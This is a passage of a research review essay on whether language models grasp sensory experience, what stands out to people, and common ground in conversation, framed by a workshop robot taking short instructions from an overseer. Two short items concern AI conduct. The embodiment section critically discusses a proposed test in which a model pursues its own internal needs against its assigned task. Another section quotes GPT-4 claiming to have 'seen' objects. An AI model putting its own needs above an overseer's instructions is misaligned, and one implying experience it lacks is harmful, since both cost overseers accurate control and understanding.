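The models did much better when the question named a particular kind of experience. On the 93 nouns that appeared in both the rating task and the first listing task, they reached 78 percent of the human level when rating and 32 percent when listing. An overseer who asks a model whether a job will be noisy may get a good answer, but she can't count on the model to mention noise unprompted. This is one reason to test separately whether models can predict what stands out to people.

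Chlapanis and colleagues tried several prompts to bring the models' answers closer to people's. Asking for up to twelve properties instead of four helped Claude Opus 4.6 somewhat, but helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro very little. Telling the models to recall times they had personally encountered the thing lowered agreement with people for all three. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of raised agreement from .27 to .34 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from .26 to .30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but didn't change it for GPT-5.4. The question about ordinary people may have worked better because a model has no personal encounters to recall.

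Training for conversation may be part of the cause. An Alibaba model trained only to predict text scored .45, compared with .36 for the version trained to follow instructions. But the researchers had to show the first model examples to get usable answers, and those examples could have influenced its answers.

Chlapanis and colleagues describe the gap as specific to abstract concepts, because models did better on concrete words in the second experiment. But models scored only .36 to .53 on concrete words, while people agreed at .92, so much of the gap between models and people remains for words like "table."

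### Telling a text-only model to "see"

If a model has sensory knowledge that it doesn't use unprompted, the right instruction might bring it out. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only models picture captions and told them to imagine seeing what each caption described. After the models wrote a continuation, the researchers checked whether the models' internal states grouped the captions more like an image model groups the pictures. They used the shared-neighbor measure from tests of whether text and image models converge.

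Without an instruction to see, the model responded to the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" by writing about where the dish comes from and where people eat it. The nearest captions in its internal representation included ones about a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural center in South Korea. When the researchers told it to see, it wrote about fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and the nearest captions were about other foods. An instruction to hear had a similar effect on sound captions, making the model's representation of them more like an audio model's.

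The improvement came from what the model wrote, since the instruction had no such benefit when the researchers measured the model's state before it wrote anything. Removing the sensory words from the continuation reduced the agreement. Adding random visual words to the captions also reduced it, so the details had to suit the scene.

Telling a text-only model to imagine seeing a scene had a small practical benefit. Wang and colleagues asked the model yes-or-no questions about images, giving it only captions that another model had written. The instruction raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1.

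Despite the paper's title, the model fills in what such a scene usually looks like rather than perceiving it. This is useful when the scene is typical. If the overseer told the workshop model to "see" the bench, it might add that the bracket is gray and the jar transparent. It might also wrongly add that both are standing still, since brackets on benches usually are.

Training can change a model's ratings much more than prompting does. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of words, then tested it on other words. Agreement between the model's pattern of similarities and people's rose from .19 to .72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score on English words to .58, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. Training on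 only the Dutch sensory ratings also improved its motor ratings.

GPT-4o-mini accepts images, but before this training its ratings for sight correlated slightly negatively with people's (−.08). This is further evidence that exposure to images doesn't guarantee good answers to questions about sight.

The training didn't carry over well between kinds of task. When Wu and colleagues instead trained the model to answer questions based on sensory ratings, its own ratings improved only a little, and on five of the eleven scales they didn't improve at all. The large gains may therefore come partly from learning how people fill in this type of questionnaire. That could still be useful to an overseer, but it would fall short of a general understanding of what things feel like.

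### What people born blind know about appearance

People born blind can't learn about color by seeing it, so what they know about it shows how much people can learn in other ways. In several studies, the neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University have tested the common view, which goes back to the philosopher John Locke, that blind people could memorize that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding. In one study, people born blind judged that two bananas are likely to be the same color, and understood why, just as sighted people did, according to the US National Eye Institute (2021). Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, adds that they could also make such inferences about objects that were new to them.

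In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colors each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects formed pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, bright colors would be useful for one object but not the other. On average, a sighted person's answers correlated at .72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's at .59.

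Blind participants seemed to work out the answers from what the objects are for. One explained that fairy tale books are usually for children and that colors get a child's attention. A sighted participant said that the ones at home were colorful. In both groups, the number of colors people gave an object closely followed other people's ratings of how much color would help it do its job (.82 for blind participants and .84 for sighted ones).

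Hauptman and colleagues put the same questions to a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text, and its answers correlated at .50 with those of each group. They describe the model as trained exclusively on text, but Xu, Peng and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models that learned from images, so its answers may not show what can be learned from text alone. When the researchers looked only at the difference in colors within each pair of objects, GPT-4's answers agreed with those of blind participants (.60) but not reliably with those of sighted participants (.23). This comparison involved only 30 pairs, but it suggests that the model's answers lacked something that sighted people get from seeing the objects.

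When asked about the instruction manual, GPT-4 began its explanation with "Most I've seen." No blind participant would have said that and meant it literally. An overseer who read it might conclude that she and the model had both seen instruction manuals, when the model had only learned how people who have seen them talk.

Blind and sighted people differ more clearly in their knowledge of animals. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with two sighted groups of 20 and 35. Participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and color, and picked the odd one out by shape. The groups agreed substantially on everything except color. Sighted people found color the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have known it best if they learned about appearance mainly by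 remembering descriptions.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer much of what they know about an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it lives. This works better for texture than for color, since furry animals are likely to resemble one another, but no one could infer that grizzlies are brown from their relation to polar bears. Inference also fails for finer differences in size. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, both blind and sighted people in the animal study judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

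Blind people may also know an object's color without using it to group objects. The same paper describes a study in which most blind participants correctly named the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not use color when sorting them. This resembles the result for the models that rated words well but listed different properties from people. Sighted people presumably use color more readily because it is one of the first things they notice about a tomato.

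Other studies find the same mixture of agreement and difference. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people agreed less about which birds or mammals are similar than about which places are, and agreed least about birds. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did. They are unlikely to have learned this by looking at red things, so language probably conveys even some of the odder associations between the senses.

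### Why people born blind are not text-only learners

These results are limited evidence for what a text-only model could know, because a person born blind lacks one sense, while a text-only model lacks all of them and has no body. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind participants listed about 1.5 times fewer visual features of things than sighted participants, but about 1.2 times more features to do with shape, texture and the sounds of animals. They had learned about many of the same objects by handling and hearing them. Blind people also have direct experience of movement, the area in which models remain weakest, from climbing stairs, carrying boxes and knocking things off tables.

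Blind children also learn words by attending to objects with other people. For example, a father might put a banana in his blind daughter's hand, keep his own hand on it, and say that it is yellow and nearly ripe. Both can feel the banana and each other's hand, so each knows they are attending to the same thing. She can't see the yellow, but she knows which object he is calling yellow. She can squeeze it, smell it, and ask whether the soft ones are yellow too. A text-only model that reads the same sentence has no perceived object to connect the word to.

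Models also learn from far more language than children do. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A blind four-year-old has heard a tiny fraction of that, but Hauptman and colleagues mention one, Kelli, who already knew that color belongs to physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. Children evidently learn much more from each sentence than models do, perhaps because they can connect it with what they are touching and what the speaker is trying to tell them.

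Research on blind people counts against the idea that a person must see things to know much about how they look. It can't show that text alone is enough, because nobody has grown up with text alone. Text-only models provide better evidence on that question, and there is now fairly strong evidence that text is enough to learn general facts about the senses.

Such facts are not enough in the workshop. If a colleague who was born blind were standing beside the overseer when the arm knocked the bench, she would hear the scrape, and she could probably tell steel from glass and roughly where the sound came from. When the overseer said "move that one away from the edge," she would have a good chance of reaching for the bracket. The text-only model might know more than she does about the colors of brackets, jars and polar bears, but it would still move the jar because it had not heard the scrape.

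## Whether models know what stands out to people

When people try to choose the same year as a stranger, picking from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most choose 2000. Language models often choose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. A mathematician might also notice that 1979 is prime, but she would probably still choose 2000 because she would expect a stranger to notice the round number first. The models can also identify 2000 as a round number, so they have the same facts as the mathematician but differ in predicting which fact will stand out to someone else.

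An overseer who gives a short instruction relies on the model to judge what stands out to people. A model may rate words for color and noise much as people do and still not know which of two objects she would expect anyone to pick.

### Naming the same number

Schelling's focal points provide a way to test whether models know what stands out to people. In a simple version of his game, two players who can't communicate each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if the numbers match. Players who choose at random win one time in a hundred. People do much better, because many choose 1, 100 or 50, the ends and the middle of the range.

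Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave 301 people and 16 models a more open version, in which participants named things such as a city, a color or any positive number. When the researchers just asked for a number, the models answered 1 only 5.8 percent of the time. When the researchers promised a reward for matching another model, the figure rose to 78.8 percent, so the models were evidently not just giving the first number that came up. When they had to match on a letter, they also turned to "e", the most common letter in English text.

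Two people gave the same answer 14 percent of the time when they had no reason to match and 31 percent when they did. For two copies of the same model, the figures were 58 and 72 percent, and for two different models they were 36 and 52 percent. Images don't seem to be necessary for matching. The text-only Llama 3.3 matched itself 81 percent of the time when it had a reason to, compared with 74 percent for GPT-4o.

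These figures are less impressive than they look because two copies of a model have the same training and similar habits. Copies already agreed more often without a reward than people did with one. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models that the partner was "another person," the rate at which copies matched each other changed by only about one percentage point. That rate doesn't measure whether their answers moved closer to what a person would say.

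### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on identical questions. The questions come from experiments that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues published in 2010, with about 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 multiple-choice questions, and there were three sets of instructions. Under "pick," participants simply chose an option. Under "guess," they tried to guess what a partner had chosen. Under "coordinate," both partners knew they were trying to choose the same option.

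The main comparison used seven models: three versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, two of Alibaba's Qwen 2 models with 72 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. All seven are text-only and date from 2024 or 2025. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders of the options, so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like agreement.

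To measure agreement, Aharon and colleagues used the coordination index, which is the chance that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If *n* players answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

CI = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

Suppose ten players choose among three options, and six choose the first, three the second and one the third. The top of the fraction is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 and the bottom is 10 × 9 = 90, so the index is 0.4. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalized index of 1.2. Players who choose at random score about 1 on this scale however many options there are, and a group that agrees completely on a question with five options scores 5.

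The table gives average normalized scores for people and for two of the model families, with no advice on how to choose.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
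| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models outscore people by the most under "pick," where nobody is trying to match. People who are free to pick follow their own tastes, which vary more across 90 people than a model's answers do across 90 runs. People's scores rise sharply when they have to think about a partner, while the models' scores change much less.

When Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of all seven models, people clearly beat the models in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate," but the models stayed competitive in Amsterdam. The researchers write that people keep this lead even over models from a single family, but the averages in the table don't support this. Much of the pooled result may come from different models favoring different options.

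Three Nottingham questions produced the largest gaps between people and models. When people tried to match each other, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from a list of times in the week, Florida from a list of North American states and provinces, and money from a list of things to win. The models split between two of the times. They most often chose chocolate as the prize when told to coordinate, and scored 2.71 on that question, compared with 4.33 for people. For the states and provinces, they tended to choose the first option listed, which doesn't help when a partner may see the list in another order.

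Many of the models' choices followed the structure of the list. Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the options by four ways of standing out: being the only one with some property, being the only one without it, being in the middle, or being the most extreme. People in Nottingham chose options of most of these kinds, while GPT-oss-120B concentrated on those in the middle. This result covers only one model and relies on another model's classifications, so it may not hold for text-only models in general.

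Raising the reasoning setting on OpenAI's two models from low to medium or high didn't help, and sometimes lowered their scores. GPT-oss-120B would write an increasingly elaborate argument and then choose the first option anyway. People can also overthink a question like this, but they usually notice that their partner is unlikely to follow the same reasoning.

### Prompting for culture

Changing the prompt helped much more. The "culture" prompt described the model and its human partner as both being from Nottingham, and instructed the model to choose what the two of them would like to do or have. Under "guess," the Llama score rose from 2.01 to 2.47 and the Qwen score from 2.11 to 2.58, compared with 1.98 for people. With this prompt, the models chose Saturday night almost every time on the question about times.

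A "saliency" prompt had little effect overall. It recommended an option "entirely different from the others," which is only one way of standing out, without asking the model what would stand out to people. The culture prompt changed the partner as well as the advice, because the plain and saliency prompts had described the model's partner as another language model. Changing the partner had made little difference to the models that Ballestero and colleagues tested, so the advice about Nottingham probably accounts for most of the culture prompt's effect, but Aharon and colleagues did not separate the two changes.

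Knowing about a place can also make a model a worse partner. With the culture prompt and high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often answered the question about years with 1978, when the football club Nottingham Forest won the English league. People in Nottingham mostly chose 2000, even though many of them could have supplied that fact.

### Agreeing with each other or with people

The coordination index measures agreement within a group, so two groups can both score high while choosing different things. On the question about states and provinces, the saliency prompt led the models to choose Ontario, the only Canadian option, almost every time. Under "coordinate" they scored 2.86 and people scored 2.88, yet people had mostly chosen Florida. A person paired with a model would usually have failed to match.

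Aharon and colleagues tested this more directly by mixing people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. In Nottingham, under "coordinate" and with the plain prompt, the mixed group scored 0.87 lower than people did alone. Taking people's average of 2.18 as the starting point, that leaves 1.31. If the mixture was half people and half model, about a quarter of the pairs join two people, a quarter join two of the model's answers, and half join a person with the model. Suppose the model's answers agreed with each other only as often as random ones, which score 1. The score *x* for a person paired with the model then follows from

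1.31 = ¼(2.18) + ¼(1) + ½*x*,

which gives *x* ≈ 1.03. The model's answers probably agreed with each other more than that, in which case *x* is lower still. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that a person and this model matched about as often as chance, or less. The culture prompt reduced the loss from 0.87 to 0.49.

Models do better when the thing that stands out is in the text they receive. In the Bargaining Table game, two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board, and each must assign every disk to one of the players. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. An obvious solution is to give each disk to the nearer player. Pairs of people earned a combined total of about 51 points. When GPT-oss, which received the positions only as written coordinates, took one side against choices that people had already made,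 the total was about 61. With a program that always applied the nearer-player rule, it was about 66. Some of the model's success came from claiming less for itself than a greedy player would, rather than from recognizing what stands out to people, since two greedy players both lose points when they claim the same disk. But the result fits the workshop example, where the model could also work out from a list of distances that the jar was the obvious thing to move.

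### What people look at

Objects can also stand out to the eye. *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (2019) recorded people's eye movements while they described pictures and found that they looked longer at the objects they described than at those they left out. A model that learns what people tend to mention in a kitchen or on a street therefore learns something about what they look at there. The match can't be perfect, because people may look for a long time at something they consider too ordinary to mention.

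Words also affect where people look. In one experiment, people who heard the verb "eat" looked toward a cake before anyone had named it. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) reproduced this preference with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, without training it on eye movements. CLIP had learned from pictures and captions which things go with eating, and this was enough to predict where people would look.

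Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, asked larger models to predict gaze directly. Ten students wore eye-tracking glasses and looked at 33 scenes, such as streets and corridors, for ten seconds each. The researchers averaged the students' gaze into one map per scene and asked four models to list the points where people would look. The average correlation between a model's map and the students' was .57 for Gemini Pro, .52 for GPT-4o, .51 for Gemini Flash and .43 for Claude.

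The prompt helped the models considerably by telling them to prioritize faces, people, vehicles, hazards and readable signs, and to favor the center of the picture slightly. The correlations therefore partly measure how well a model can find a face or a car, which is different from knowing without being told that people look at them. The students had no such instructions and expected only to say later which pictures they liked.

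An earlier test, *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), is weak evidence that models miss conspicuous things. The researchers showed models pictures with one odd item among many similar ones and asked how it differed, for example in color, size or shape. GPT-4o scored 47.6 out of 100 on photographs and 89.2 on simple computer-made displays. Telling it where the odd item was in the photograph should have helped if the problem was noticing the item, but its score was then 47.3. The model more likely had trouble choosing the right labels, especially since an item in a photograph could differ in several ways at once. Newer models have also replaced GPT-4o, so the result is of little use for judging current ones.

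These models were all given pictures. A text-only model would need a different test, such as reading a description of a scene and predicting what people who saw it noticed first. The closest evidence is less encouraging than the gaze studies, because models that rate words well often mention different things than people do when the instructions don't specify what kind of thing to mention.

### A person made of dots

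People are especially sensitive to the way other people move. Psychologists study this with point-light displays, in which a dozen or so dots mark the joints of a moving body and nothing else is visible. Most viewers see a person at once and can often tell what the person is doing. If an overseer looks up because somebody walks past, a model that can't recognize the movement won't be able to identify what drew her attention.

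In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) tested six models that accept images, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They made 228 clips from recordings of real movements, such as mopping a floor, boxing or shaking hands, and gave the models three possible labels for each. On clips of one person, the models chose the right action 29 to 41 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Two human testers scored about 93 percent.

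The models received much less than a viewer normally does, only eight consecutive frames, each 128 pixels across. At an ordinary 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second of a dance or a walk. If the human testers watched whole clips, the comparison was unfair. However, *Classifying daily activities needs posture, reconstructing them needs motion* (2026) found that software can classify everyday activities accurately from body position alone, so even a few frames should contain useful information. Models also have trouble producing point-light animations. When Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 53 models to do so in *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?*, over 90 percent couldn't make even a basic human figure.

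In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), the same research group argues that such failures come from models having no body. People understand a movement partly by relating it to movements they can make themselves. A body also produces internal signals, such as hunger, fatigue and pain, that people must keep within limits to survive. The group calls monitoring these states internal embodiment, and proposes giving models something that does the same job. *Neuron* published a version of the paper on April 1, 2026, according to *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026).

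The researchers think this would make models safer. Marco Iacoboni, one of the researchers, argues in UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* that without internal costs, a model has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors or resist manipulation. The proposed signals could track the model's uncertainty or how much load a task puts on it, and affect what it does next, without having to copy human biology.

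The point-light test is weak support for this argument. UCLA Health attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but also says that newborns recognize the figures. Newborns have moved in the womb, and some researchers think they may acquire the sensitivity there, but they have much less bodily experience than adults. Models have also improved without gaining bodily experience. Gemini 2.0 mistook a still picture of a point-light figure for a constellation, while later versions recognized the body.

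Kadambi and colleagues reply that every model they tried, the latest from October 2025, still failed when the picture was turned by only 20 degrees. But rotation can also make models misread ordinary pictures. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 correctly described a portrait of an elderly man, then called him a proboscis monkey when the researchers turned the portrait 90 degrees. This may be because models are trained on few sideways pictures.

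The safety argument doesn't depend on the dots, and part of it is persuasive. A workshop model that tracked its uncertainty might ask about the jar and the bracket before moving either. But a model can track its uncertainty without anything like hunger, and people make overconfident errors and fall for manipulation despite having bodies. Internal needs could also conflict with an overseer's wishes. One of the tests that Kadambi and colleagues propose would have a model keep its internal state stable by resting or looking for "food," even when this conflicts with its task, and an overseer who had told the arm to move a bracket might not want that.

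### What stands out to one person now

A model that can predict what attracts most people may still not know what attracted a particular person. Aharon and colleagues gave models maps from 65 real searches for missing hikers and asked where each hiker was found. Across all the searches, the best of four prompts about how people move and what attracts them reduced the average error by only 11 meters. It helped more in the 36 cases where, according to GPT-5.5, the hiker had ended up near a feature such as a trail junction or a lake, reducing the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 meters. But GPT-5.5 identified those cases from maps that showed where the hiker was, whereas a search team doesn't know beforehand whether a missing hiker went where hikers usually go.

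When an overseer is working at a bench, her eyes are good evidence of what she is attending to. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took 1,360 photographs of people looking at one of several objects on a table and asked models to identify the object. The models did much worse than people, mainly because they relied on the direction of the head rather than the eyes. If the overseer's head pointed toward a jar while she glanced sideways at a bracket, such a model would choose the jar. The researchers attribute the mistake to training data rather than model design, so better examples could probably correct it.

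A text-only model can't see where the operator is looking, but it could use a written record of her gaze. If the camera software added "the operator looked at the bracket one second ago" to the scene description, the model would have a good reason to choose the bracket. Without such a record, the jar is still the better guess, based on what the model has learned about people in general.

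## Whether people and models build common ground in conversation

The workshop model could have asked which object the overseer meant instead of guessing. People often ask such questions and remember the answers, so the next reference to the same thing takes less work. Researchers have tested whether language models do either, first in text-only conversations and then in games where both partners can see the objects.

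### How often models check

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three kinds of message that help people understand each other. A clarification checks what the other person meant, a follow-up question asks for more, and an acknowledgment such as "I see" signals understanding. For example, a student told an English teacher that she led her class, rather like a president or mayor, and the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" Given the same conversation, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 replied that this was great to hear and that leading a class is a big responsibility. Unlike GPT-3.5's reply, the teacher's question would have revealed a misunderstanding of what the student meant.

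The researchers took 300 text conversations in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a charity donation. For each of that person's messages, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labeled the acts in both versions. On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than the person's to contain one of the three acts. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28 percent of their messages, and GPT-3.5 in 11 percent. People asked for clarification in 3 percent, and GPT-3.5 never did.

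Some of this gap comes from how the researchers counted acknowledgments. They counted a message only if it did nothing else, so a reply that began "I understand" and then gave advice didn't count. This counting rule doesn't explain the missing questions, though.

A question also has to come at the right moment. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

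where *p*ₒ is the share of messages on which two speakers agree about whether to use an act, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. For follow-up questions in emotional support, κ was about 0.12 between GPT-3.5 and the original speakers, compared with 0.36 between two people. In every hundred messages, the person asked a follow-up 28 times. A κ of 0.12 means that GPT-3.5 asked one in only about five of those places, when chance alone would give three.

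To find the cause, the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it at ten points in each. Learning to imitate example answers made no clear difference. Training on raters' preferences steadily lowered the model's agreement with people about when to ask and acknowledge. The preference-trained version acknowledged and clarified more often than before, but at the wrong times, and it asked fewer follow-up questions. In a separate set of Llama models, trained on real people's preferences, these acts became both rarer and worse timed.

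The preference data suggest a reason. In the set used for Mistral, 18.4 percent of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8 percent of the preferred ones. Raters comparing two single replies will tend to favor the one that does the task over the one that asks about it, and they don't see whether asking would have led to a better result two messages later.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions didn't make it ask them when people would. Follow-up questions rose to 42 percent of its messages, far more than people asked, and the timing of its few clarifying questions matched people's slightly less well than chance. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the result may still apply because later models were also trained on preferences.

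### Questions in real chat logs

Two years later, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations between people and models in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*. They labeled messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models, and from the logs of Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person plays the assistant.

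Users asked for clarification in about 6 percent of their messages, and the models did so in 2 percent. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models. The models answered more than the user had asked in 45 percent of their messages, while human assistants did so in 5 percent. This left users to make the corrections, and about 23 percent of their messages to models corrected the assistant or restated a request, compared with 7 percent of messages to human assistants. Some users gave up and started again. Among people with several WildChat sessions, 10.7 percent of sessions began by repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour.

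The tasks in the three collections differ, so the comparison with human assistants is rough. Users also have more reason than assistants to ask follow-up questions, because they want the information. But when the assistant was human, users asked only 1.7 times as many follow-up questions as the assistant did.

Users were more likely to signal a misunderstanding right after signaling one than at the start of a conversation (30 versus 12 percent in WildChat, 32 versus 8 percent in Bing Chat). Shaikh and colleagues describe the failures as compounding, which is plausible because a model that has misread a task may build its next answer on the misreading. But some requests are hard or ask for something the model can't do, and these would produce repeated complaints even if no failure caused the next.

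The researchers then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a small "forecaster" model to predict from a request whether the user would follow the answer by correcting the assistant, clearing up an ambiguity, asking for more, or doing none of these. They kept requests on which the forecaster was confident and right. A model passes on "I need to remove a heart" if it asks for clarification, and on a request to convert one data type to another in a program if it just answers.

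Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 percent accuracy. Choosing at random among the three possible responses would score 33 percent. The models were right on 96 percent of the requests that called for no question and on 2 percent of the rest. Since about a quarter of the requests call for no question, a model that never asked one would have scored about the same.

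RIFTS may overstate how often a model should ask a question before answering, because it treats a user's later request for more as a sign that the model should have asked one. One of its requests is for a five-letter name for a technical blog. A user who gets some names and then asks for others may have been happy to see the first batch.

In the proposed remedy, the system instructs the model to ask for clarification when the forecaster predicts a misunderstanding, and to ask a follow-up question when it predicts that the user will want more. This raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 24 to 54 percent. The forecaster is only slightly better than chance over conversations in general, and it was trained on the same kind of labels that define a right answer on RIFTS, which gives it an advantage there. The score also counts questions and doesn't measure whether the conversation went better. Still,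 Llama 3.1 8B takes only text and asked many more questions once it was told when to, so its lack of sight was not what had stopped it from asking.

How often a model should ask depends on how serious a mistake would be. Jokinen and Traum (2026), in *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, describe a trade-off between mutual understanding and the effort it takes, and note that correcting a mistake early takes less effort than correcting it late. In the workshop, a wrong guess could break a jar, while a question takes the overseer a few seconds to answer.

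### Twelve baskets and a "scary rodent"

Perhaps models would do better if they could see what their partners were talking about. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested this with a typed version of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's card game, using pictures of baskets that have no obvious names. A director saw 12 baskets in a target order and described them one at a time. A matcher, who had the same baskets plus a few extras, arranged the 12 in that order. They could exchange as many messages as they liked and played four rounds, with the same baskets in a new order each time. A person or GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that accepts images, could play either role. In total, 89 pairs finished the game.

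One human pair tried several descriptions of a basket in the first two rounds and by the third was calling it the "scary rodent." In 1996, Clark and the psychologist Susan Brennan, who also worked on this experiment, introduced the term "conceptual pact" for this kind of temporary agreement between two speakers about how to describe something. Unlike the ordinary meaning of a word, a pact holds only for the two speakers, so a new matcher told to find the scary rodent might not know what to look for. People tend to keep a pact even when a more efficient description would do.

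The table shows how each kind of pair changed from one round to the next. Chance could explain the changes marked with an asterisk.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy per round | Words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 points | −75 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3 points | +11* |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | −15.3 points | −25* |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | −1.1 points* | −129* |

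Human pairs improved from 80 percent accuracy to over 90 percent while using fewer words. Pairs of GPT-5.2 started higher, at 92.2 percent, but fell to 76.6 percent. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round, and hadn't cut back by the last. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85 percent and then fell sharply. When a person directed GPT-5.2, the pair started with the lowest accuracy of the four pairings, didn't improve, and needed the most words.

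The transcripts suggest several causes. As director, GPT-5.2 sometimes added new details to a description that had already worked, described baskets in the wrong order, or described the wrong basket. As matcher, it often repeated the director's whole description back, where a person would type "got it." In one game, the human director adopted GPT-5.2's phrase "little feet" for a basket, but GPT-5.2 kept bringing back other terms from earlier rounds, such as "red eyes." Some human matchers asked their AI director questions at first and then seemed to give up.

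A director who changes a description that worked is failing to use common ground, whereas one who skips from the third basket to the fifth has lost track of the task and would mislead even a partner who understood every word. Much of the drop in accuracy may come from directors losing track of the task.

### How much the settings mattered

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground." They turned off its reasoning in the main runs so that people wouldn't have to wait for replies. They also ran a few games between two copies of GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, with the following percent accuracy.

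| Reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (18 pairs) | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| Low | 100 | 91.7 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Medium | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100 | 91.7 |
| High | 91.7 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 100 |

The researchers see no evidence of common ground here because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but a pair that starts at 92 or 100 percent has almost no room to rise. More noticeably, the decline disappeared. The researchers ran each setting at most twice, and one misplaced basket lowers accuracy by 8.3 points, so the differences among the three reasoning levels mean little.

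At every level of reasoning, the pairs still used more than 1,100 words in the last round. But with high reasoning, they went from using 663 words to describe the baskets in the first round to 327 in the fourth, and about 70 percent of the words in each description came from the previous one. That looks rather like the beginning of a pact, but it could also be an accident of one or two games, because the descriptions got longer with medium reasoning.

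The instructions may have contributed too. In its prompt as director, GPT-5.2 was told that feedback from earlier rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets," although the same 12 appeared in every round. A director that took this literally would have had no reason to reuse an old name. GPT-5.2 was also told to encourage the matcher to confirm each placement, which accounts for some of the tedious confirming. However, accuracy still fell from 100 to 75 percent with a simpler prompt that left out the advice on communication.

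Pairs of different models did worse than pairs of the same model. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50 percent whichever one directed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 62.5 percent with one assignment of roles and 8.3 percent with the roles swapped, again in one or two games each. These three models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them. GPT-5.2's failures are a poor guide to what the newer models can do, given how much a change of setting improved its results.

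### Copies that understand each other

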